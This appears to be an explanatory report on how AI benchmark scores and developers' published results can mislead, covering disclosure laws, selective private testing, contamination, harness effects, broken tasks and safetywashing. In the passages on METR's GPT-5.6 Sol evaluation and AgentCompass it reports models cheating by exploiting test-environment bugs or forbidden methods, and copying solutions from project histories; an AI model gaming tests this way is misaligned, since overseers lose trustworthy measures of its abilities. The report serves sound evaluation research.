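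California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments their framework calls for, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which provides some of the protection against fraud that unravelling depends on.

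New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. European officials may therefore have information that the public version leaves out. Bowen and colleagues noted that the second draft of the code would have required these reports to compare a model's risks with and without safeguards.

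Readers have less reason to be suspicious of silence when developers are penalized for hiding results. In Dye's model with a 50% chance that a result exists, suppose a developer that hides a result faces an expected penalty of 0.1, measured on the same scale as quality. It will then hide only results below 0.32, and silent developers' AI models will have an average quality of 0.42. If the expected penalty is 0.5, no developer hides anything, so silence means only that there is no result, and readers' estimate stays at 0.5.

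But a penalty for hiding results also weakens the incentive to test. Without one, a developer that tests its model can publish a result above 0.41 and hide a lower one, which gives it an average estimate of 0.59. A developer that doesn't test gets 0.41, so testing raises the estimate by 0.17. If developers have to publish every result, the estimate averages 0.5 whether or not they test, so even a cheap test would lose them money.

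A law can avoid this by requiring developers to run the test as well as publish the result. A missing result then means that the developer has redacted it or broken the law. SB 53 does this only in part, because developers must carry out the assessments in their frameworks but write the frameworks themselves. A developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to publish, so readers need to look for omissions in the framework as well as in the system card.

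SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 20 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's April 2026 rate. Fines that small are unlikely to deter a large developer by themselves, although the publicity might.

Duties that begin when a model is released also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The public doesn't receive these summaries, so an outside reader who hears nothing about an unreleased model still can't tell whether the developer found a danger, found none or didn't look.

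## How tuning and selection change the meaning of benchmark scores

A developer can publish a benchmark score with every setting attached and still give readers a number that overstates its model. To see how, it helps to split the score into three parts:

score = ability + tuning + noise

Ability is how well the model does the kind of work the benchmark is meant to represent. Tuning is anything that raises the score without raising ability, such as training on the test questions. Noise is chance variation in the score, because a different set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different result.

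Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so it will often be around 73% or 77%. If one model is tested once, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But if somebody picks out a score because it is high, luck is more likely to have raised it, which favours the developer.

### The best of several noisy scores

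A developer might test two equally good variants of its model and publish the higher score. If luck is equally likely to raise or lower each score by 2 points, the published score is too low only when both variants are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 2 points too high, so the average error is +1. With ten variants, the chance that all are unlucky is 1 in 1,024, so the published score is almost always too high.

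Real noise roughly follows a bell curve, so each extra attempt raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The last column uses the 500-task example.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the noise | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 |

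The table assumes that the variants are equally able and that their luck is independent. In practice, variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large, because luck that all the variants share can't put one ahead of another.

If the variants differ in ability, picking the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. When the real differences are as large as the noise, the top scorer of ten will on average score about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise above the average variant, and half of that lead will come from greater ability.

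On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted its model to look safe could publish the lowest of ten results. By the same arithmetic as in the 500-task example, this would understate the model's ability by about 3 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Among the private variants tested from January to March 2025, the researchers traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They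 found none from academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit of such testing, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

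Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile: about 50 points for 20 variants and about 100 points for 10. The simulated variants differed in quality, so part of either gain would come from finding a better model. In another test, on the real leaderboard, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

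How much private testing distorts the ranking depends on who else can do it. Suppose developer A's model is worse than developer B's by one standard deviation of the noise in scores, and that all variants from the same developer are equally good, with independent noise in their scores.

| Private testing | Chance that the worse model ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Each developer tests one variant | 24% |
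| Only A tests ten and publishes the best | 68% |
| Both test ten and publish the best | 11% |

If two developers each test ten variants and report the best score, both scores are inflated, but the ranking is more reliable than if each had tested one. This is because the best of ten scores varies less from one set of tests to the next than a single score does. The ranking is biased when only one developer can test many variants, which Singh and colleagues suspect happened on Chatbot Arena.

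Luck in the private phase affects the published score only if the votes from that phase still count. An operator could discard those votes and rate the released model on new ones. The developer would then keep only the real advantage of having chosen a variant that voters like. Customers might not benefit from that choice, because the paper says nothing ensured that the version on the leaderboard was the version on sale.

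More than half of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and the paper discloses that some of them had submitted models to the leaderboard. These ties are a reason to check their count of private variants, which required working out who had made anonymous models, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes, including publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would help more than the limit, because the best of three scores is still 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. If all the scores were public, readers could see how many attempts the developer had made and correct for them.

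### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard's top score would tend to be too high even if each developer submitted only one model, because readers who look at the winner are selecting a high score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?*, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The method starts with each model's result on each task. A computer draws a random sample of tasks, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on that sample. It then compares the winner's score on the sample with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average difference over 5,000 samples, scaled down because the full benchmark is less noisy than the samples, estimates how much of the top score is due to luck. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark. Otherwise the method would treat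 small gaps on the leaderboard, which may themselves be due to luck, as real differences between models.

Xu and colleagues applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In February 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, many of which combined a model with a particular harness. The top two entries both scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The third-placed entry came top in 26% of the samples, almost as often as either leader. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark couldn't separate.

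Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the winner's curse, the upward bias in the top score that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. Halving this bias takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the correction, the researchers chose each winner using half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. An individual winner's corrected score can still have a large error, because the method estimates only how much luck raises winners' scores on average. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction removed most of the bias but reduced the typical size of the error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.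 The correction also doesn't account for leaked questions, faulty tasks or variants that a developer tested but never submitted.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested privately. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

The top model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages results from six benchmarks, led its nearest rival from another provider by 2.61 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a single attempt would produce a lead that large about 0.45% of the time. The chance of at least one such lead grows with each independent attempt, and the twelfth raises it from 4.9% to 5.3%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

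Luck has less effect when the variants are similar. If they were as similar as the models Yang and Chen found in public families, the same lead would survive 13 to 17 attempts. It would survive 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

That correlation is hard to establish even with full access to the variants. In one family that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 for the variants' answers over all questions but only 0.46 for their overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, and the smaller one, GSM8K, accounted for 9% of the questions and 91% of the noise. The figure of 0.46 also depends on the assumption that a new test would have new questions on the same subjects. When the researchers also let the subjects in the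 larger benchmark, MMLU, vary, the correlation rose to 0.92. A reader who has only the winning score can't choose between these figures or apply them to another developer's models.

Private testing hardly matters for most of the leaderboard, because the leads are too small to mean much anyway. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers and found only three convincing leads, even assuming that no developer had tested anything privately. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. With a lead of that size, the probability that the higher-ranked model is really better is about 57%, given no other information. Some leads do hold up, such as one of 3.01 standard errors on a newer version of the leaderboard, which survived every adjustment for 27 variants.

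These calculations assume that the developer picked one variant from a fixed set. A developer that uses each test result to build its next variant is also tuning.

### Training on the test

Companies that test models on Chatbot Arena can also collect the prompts users send and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment doesn't show whether Google or OpenAI used Arena data this way.

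The most direct form of tuning is contamination, which means training on the test questions. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately with their own language models. The contaminated models reached competitive benchmark scores but wrote somewhat worse text.

A developer can also contaminate a model by accident. The researchers found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, compared with 1% for its predecessor. One possible cause is the filtering software that developers use to select high-quality web pages. When the researchers mixed 35 benchmark questions into almost 100,000 web documents, one widely used filter ranked all the MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. A developer that kept only that 5% would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in its training data.

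Ten models all scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on the MMLU questions found in OLMo-2's data than on the rest. Contamination may explain the gap, but the leaked questions may also have been easier.

Godey and colleagues describe the incentive to contaminate as a game. Each developer chooses a level of contamination c between 0 and 1, and c̄ is the average level among its rivals:

payoff = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

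The first term is the reward for scoring higher than rivals through contamination. The second is the damage to the model's general quality. In the third, p(c) is the probability of detection and β is the penalty. The last term, γ, is a fixed amount subtracted only if c is above zero.

As an invented example, let m = 10, α = 4, β = 10 and γ = 0.5, and let the probability of detection be c². Before the fixed cost, the developer's net gain from contamination is 6c − 10c², which reaches its maximum of 0.9 at c = 0.3. This is more than the fixed cost of 0.5, so the developer is better off with contamination.

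| | Rivals don't contaminate | Rivals choose 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't contaminate | 0 | −3.0 |
| Developer chooses 0.3 | 0.4 | −2.6 |

Contaminating raises the developer's payoff by 0.4. Its rivals' choices affect everyone's payoff but not this gain, because c̄ enters the payoff separately from c. Every developer therefore chooses 0.3. Nobody gains a lead, and each ends up with a payoff of −2.6 when all could have had 0.

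In general, every developer contaminates if the reward m exceeds the damage α and the best achievable gain covers the fixed cost. If the penalty in the example doubled to 20, the best level of contamination would fall to 0.15 and the gain to 0.45. That gain wouldn't cover the fixed cost, so contamination would stop. Developers choose an intermediate level only if the risk of detection rises faster and faster with contamination. If the risk rose linearly, they would choose either no contamination or as much as possible.

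Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers. Godey and colleagues argue that m probably exceeds α because the field rewards benchmark scores more than good writing. They also argue that mild contamination is hard to prove. They report that they didn't remove test questions from their own training data because they would be comparing their models with others whose makers might not have done so either. This is the choice the model predicts, though one team's choice is weak evidence about an industry.

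### Accurate scores on too narrow a test

Even if every test question stays secret, a developer that knows which skills a benchmark covers can tune its model to the benchmark by training on those skills and neglecting others. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that this can leave society worse off.

Suppose a model has two skills, mathematics and giving safe medical advice, and society values them equally. The developer has limited resources, so the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. A balanced model has 0.71 in each skill. If the benchmark tests only mathematics, the developer gets the highest score from a model with 1 in mathematics and 0 in medical advice. The benchmark score rises from 0.71 to 1, while the average skill falls from 0.71 to 0.50.

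The score of 1 accurately measures the model's mathematics, but not its general usefulness, since the score rose because the model got worse at something else.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter. This means such a test can fail, not that every narrow test does harm. For example, if training in mathematics also improved a model's medical advice, leaving medicine out of the test could do little or no harm.

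As a remedy, they propose drawing the test tasks at random and keeping the draw secret until the developer has built its model. In the example, a developer that thought each skill equally likely to be tested would build the balanced model. If it put the chance of mathematics at 80%, it would choose 0.97 in mathematics and 0.24 in medical advice. The average would be 0.61, which is better than 0.50 but well below the balanced model's 0.71.

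However, an evaluator can draw only from tasks it knows about. If it has never thought of testing medical advice, a secret draw helps there only because the developer wrongly believes the subject might come up. After several rounds, the developer will notice that it never does. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding tasks, for example by following up users' reports of failures that existing tests missed.

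A simulation tested this using the answers of 48 AI models to the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It reduced the questions to eight underlying skills, and the evaluator began with tasks that used only four of them. When the evaluator added no tasks, the simulated developer gradually learned what to expect and specialized. When the evaluator kept adding tasks to cover the missing skills, the harm grew at first and then shrank. The simulated developer was a formula, so the results show that the theory is consistent but not that companies behave this way.

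An evaluator that uses fewer tasks in each round reveals less about its future tests, but its scores are noisier. Cutting a test from 500 tasks to 125 doubles the noise in each score, and with it the winner's curse. Truong and colleagues add that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark can lose its meaning even if nobody tunes to it, because models improve and the questions stay the same. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build this into a version of the score formula:

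score = quality + systematic bias + noise / validity

Systematic bias includes the effects of tuning. Validity is the sum of each question's power to distinguish between the best current models. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to those models' level, and little when all or none of them can answer it. It also contributes less if developers have seen it or trained for it. A fixed set of questions therefore loses validity as models improve, and the noise term grows.

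Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each question on a new 100-question test and another has a 40% chance. If results on different questions are independent, the better model will score higher more than 99% of the time. Some years later, two new models can both solve 90 of the questions, and have 60% and 40% chances of solving each of the remaining ten. The better model will now score higher only 76% of the time, tie 12% of the time and lose 13% of the time.

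In this example, the noise in raw points has shrunk, because luck has no effect on 90 of the questions. But the expected gap between the models has shrunk much more, from 20 points to 2. Esposito and Zhang's formula keeps the effect of quality fixed, so a smaller gap shows up in it as greater noise. Getting nearly the same score on repeated runs of a worn-out test is therefore not reassuring.

The paper assumes that the cost of writing a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, which would make worn-out questions more expensive to replace. It also assumes that companies that make benchmarks collect only part of the value that good benchmarks have for others, which implies that they invest too little in them.

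The decline in informativeness follows from how the paper's formula is built, and the paper doesn't test it. Its data cover the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through a platform called micro1. Their premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the assumption that expert judgement is scarce, but it doesn't show how quickly any benchmark becomes less informative. Measuring that would require repeated scores from the same benchmark and an independent measure of the models' quality.

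Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers publish how they write and check their questions but keep the questions secret while the test is in use, which would slow contamination.

### When every developer tunes

Tuning doesn't always ruin a comparison. In this example with invented scores, three developers either tune equally or don't.

| Developer | Ability | Score if each adds 10 points | Score if they add 16, 10 and 4 points |
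|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 76 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 74 |

If readers know that all three have tuned equally, they can rank the models correctly and see that C is 10 points better than A, even without knowing how much tuning there was. They would need that amount to find the models' actual abilities, since a score of 80 could mean an ability of 70 or 60. Readers who knew the unequal amounts in the last column could subtract them and recover both the ranking and the abilities. If the amounts are unequal and hidden, readers will get both wrong.

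A benchmark ranking becomes less informative as hidden differences in tuning grow. Suppose the difference in ability between two models has a standard deviation of 5 points, and noise in the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developers have tuned equally, the higher-scoring model is better 88% of the time. If the amount that tuning adds to each score also differs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, this falls to 74%. With a standard deviation of 10 points it falls to 65%, compared with 50% for a ranking that carries no information.

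In Godey and colleagues' game, every developer has the same incentives, so all choose the same level of contamination and the ranking does not change. Real developers' incentives probably differ. With the earlier numbers, a developer facing a penalty of 10 would choose a level of 0.3, while one with more to lose, facing a penalty of 20, would not contaminate at all. If their models were equally good, the second developer's would rank lower because it was not contaminated.

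Even equal tuning can hide the difference between models near the top of the scale. If two models had true scores of 92% and 97%, tuning that was enough to add 10 points to each would bring both to the 100% maximum.

Equal tuning is least harmful to a buyer who only needs to know which of several models is best. It is more harmful to a buyer who needs to know whether any of them is good enough. An official who compares a danger score with a fixed threshold also needs the absolute score to be accurate. If all developers' training data contained the same leaked biology questions, the official could still tell which model knew the most biology, but might conclude that all the models had crossed a threshold that none had reached.

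## How far published results agree with independent measurement

An outsider can check a published score by running the same test on the same model. On question-and-answer tests, outsiders have mostly got the same result as the developer. Epoch AI compared its own scores with developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It used one model from each of eight developers, choosing the highest-scoring one it had tested.

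| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is probably rare.

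The comparison makes large exaggerations on this benchmark unlikely, but it could easily have missed small ones. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so only a gap of about 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant. With a standard error of 2.7, the comparison would have detected a 3-point exaggeration only about one time in five. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave a higher figure than Epoch's, and the average gap for the seven was 1.1 points. If each developer were equally likely to score above or below Epoch's figure, at least six of the seven would score above it about 6% of the time. Slight inflation is therefore possible, but seven models are too few to tell.

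Rerunning a test also can't detect every kind of score inflation, because a model trained on the questions will do just as well when an outsider runs the test.

### Accurate scores on a favourable choice of tests

A developer can also report accurate scores that together give too good an impression of a model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

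DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 were almost equal on GPQA, scoring 90% and 91%. But on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose tasks are also not public, they scored 46% and 63%. CAISI's combined estimate gives Opus about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so if DeepSeek had a 50% chance, Opus would have about a 75% chance.

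CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't select them to make DeepSeek's model look bad. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its model did well, or tuned the model for well-known tests. The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's own choices. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields and has only one benchmark for abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counts for a fifth of the result.

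### When the model has to act

Developers and outsiders agree much less often on the results of agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a task over many steps. For *AgentCompass* (2026), a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran seven models on eight benchmarks, averaged three runs of each, and compared the results with official scores where it could find them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official figure on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 15.0 points above its official figure on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

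Much of the disagreement probably comes from the harness. On a multilingual set of programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44% with one harness and 63% with another, while a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72% to 62%. DeepSeek led by 28 points with the first harness, and Gemini led by one point with the second. Both rankings are valid for the harness used, but a buyer who saw only one might choose the wrong model for the harness they planned to use.

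When an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the outsider may have set the model up badly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that its scores on that benchmark rose significantly in February 2026, after Epoch improved its harness and test environments and raised its limits on model output. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing the harness can move GPT-5's score on the same benchmark by up to 11 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computers used can also shift a score by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models.

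### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. A model scores well if it finishes the games in few moves compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that each developer designed for its own model. With OpenAI's features, Astra keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in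 the Standard one.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view as the game went on. On the public games, turning on OpenAI's two memory settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

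OpenAI gains from a harness that raises its scores, but it has a good argument for using this one, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, use the same settings. The 99.9% score is more relevant to customers who will use Astra with those settings, but the 62.7% is better for comparing developers because ARC Prize tests all models that way. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

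Readers misjudge a model's improvement when they compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. That makes the improvement look like 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

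### How to count a cheat

An evaluator also has to decide what to do when a model breaks the rules. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

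| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's score substantially. In an invented example, a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four tasks are left out. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved any of those four honestly, and the 70% figure is too high unless it could have solved them all. The 50% figure is accurate only if it would have solved half of them. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

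METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. METR's judgement is therefore not wholly separate evidence for a reader who has already taken OpenAI's scores into account.

Most published scores don't include a count of suspected cheating. *AgentCompass* checked correct solutions to two sets of programming tasks for cheating and flagged 39% of GLM-5.2's but less than 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 is also the model that scored 15 points above its official result. The researchers flagged anything that looked like cheating, without proof that it had produced the correct answer, so many of GLM-5.2's flagged solutions may not have depended on it.

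### Faults in the test itself

A developer and an outsider can agree on a score and both be misled if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a bug in real software and checks the fix with tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

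OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the instructions didn't specify. One required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to add.

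These faults make scores too low, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them too high. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task, from memory for at least some tasks. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply a detail that the instructions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them referred to the later software version that introduced the missing detail.

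A model that solved every SWE-bench Verified task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The record was already 80.9%, which left little room for better programming to raise the score. A further increase could easily come from better memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review combining AI agents with human judgement found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public tasks, and that a separate group of engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second.

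Some of those tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Most of the others have tests that require something the instructions omit or contradict, so a model has to guess it, remember it or find the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

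*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, separately audited the whole set and found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's audit, since "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken". The separate audit is useful because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and might have had other reasons to retire them.

A repair that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified. If that rate holds, a model that scores 60% produces acceptable repairs for about 30% of the tasks. The repairs came from 2024 and 2025 models, which, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on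 what the models could do.

### How much another score adds

Developers now often publish forty or more scores with a model, but these carry much less information than the same number of independent measurements would. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of all possible pairings. They could predict most of a model's scores fairly well from two numbers.

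One number tracks general ability. The other separates models that lean towards programming and long documents from models that lean towards competition mathematics and web research. If a₁ and a₂ are the two numbers for a model, and b₁ and b₂ are the matching numbers for a benchmark, the method predicts

score = overall average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The calculation replaces each percentage with the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. It fits all the numbers to the known scores and then fills in the missing scores.

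When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. In a harder test, they predicted scores for 27 newer models using only data from older models and five known scores for each new one. The median error was 4.8 points, which slightly understates the true error because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error. Predicted scores put two models in the right order 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their real scores were at least five points apart.

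If the errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 6.8. For a reader whose guess about an unfamiliar model's score had a standard deviation of 20 points, the model's other scores would remove about 88% of the variance, and the actual score could remove only the remaining 12%. In practice, large errors are more common than a bell curve would produce, so an occasional score will be a surprise.

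Agreement between scores doesn't prove that they are right. If a developer tunes its model for all the popular benchmarks, its scores will rise together and remain easy to predict. Forty high scores are then not forty independent confirmations, just as ten commentators relying on one system card are not ten independent sources.

### Why a predictable score is still useful

A predictable score can help readers catch errors, because they know roughly what it should be. In a hypothetical set of 100 published scores, 10 are badly inflated. Of those 10, 8 are at least 15 points above their predictions, but only 4 of the 90 sound scores are. A score that far above its prediction then has a 67% chance of being inflated (8 out of 12), while any other score has about a 2% chance (2 out of 88).

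These numbers are invented. A surprisingly high score can have innocent causes, such as a better harness or the developer's work on one particular skill, but an outsider with money for only a few reruns could start with the most surprising scores.

Prediction can also help when a developer leaves out a result. If a reader estimates from a model's other scores that it would get about 70% on the missing test, that estimate is a better starting point than the average for all models, and the reader doesn't need to assume the worst.

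Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that predictions are unreliable for a model that doesn't resemble any earlier one, or for a benchmark with few known scores. Both conditions could hold for a model with a new kind of dangerous ability. Even a typical error of four or five points is too large if the prediction falls close to a danger threshold, so ordinary scores on other tests don't make it safe for a developer to skip a danger test. Unlike a predicted total, an actual test also shows which tasks the model fails.

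### Safety scores that track ability

A high score on a safety benchmark may reflect little more than a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

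A study of 26 chat models treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of whether people would like a model's answers, as measures of alignment. General capability had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench tracked ability at least as closely as many tests designed to measure it. MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.80 with the computing used to train the models.

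The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. If models of a certain ability usually score 80 on a safety benchmark, a score of 80 from a new model of that ability is no evidence of extra safety work, even if the developer's previous model scored 70. A score of 90 would be evidence of such work.

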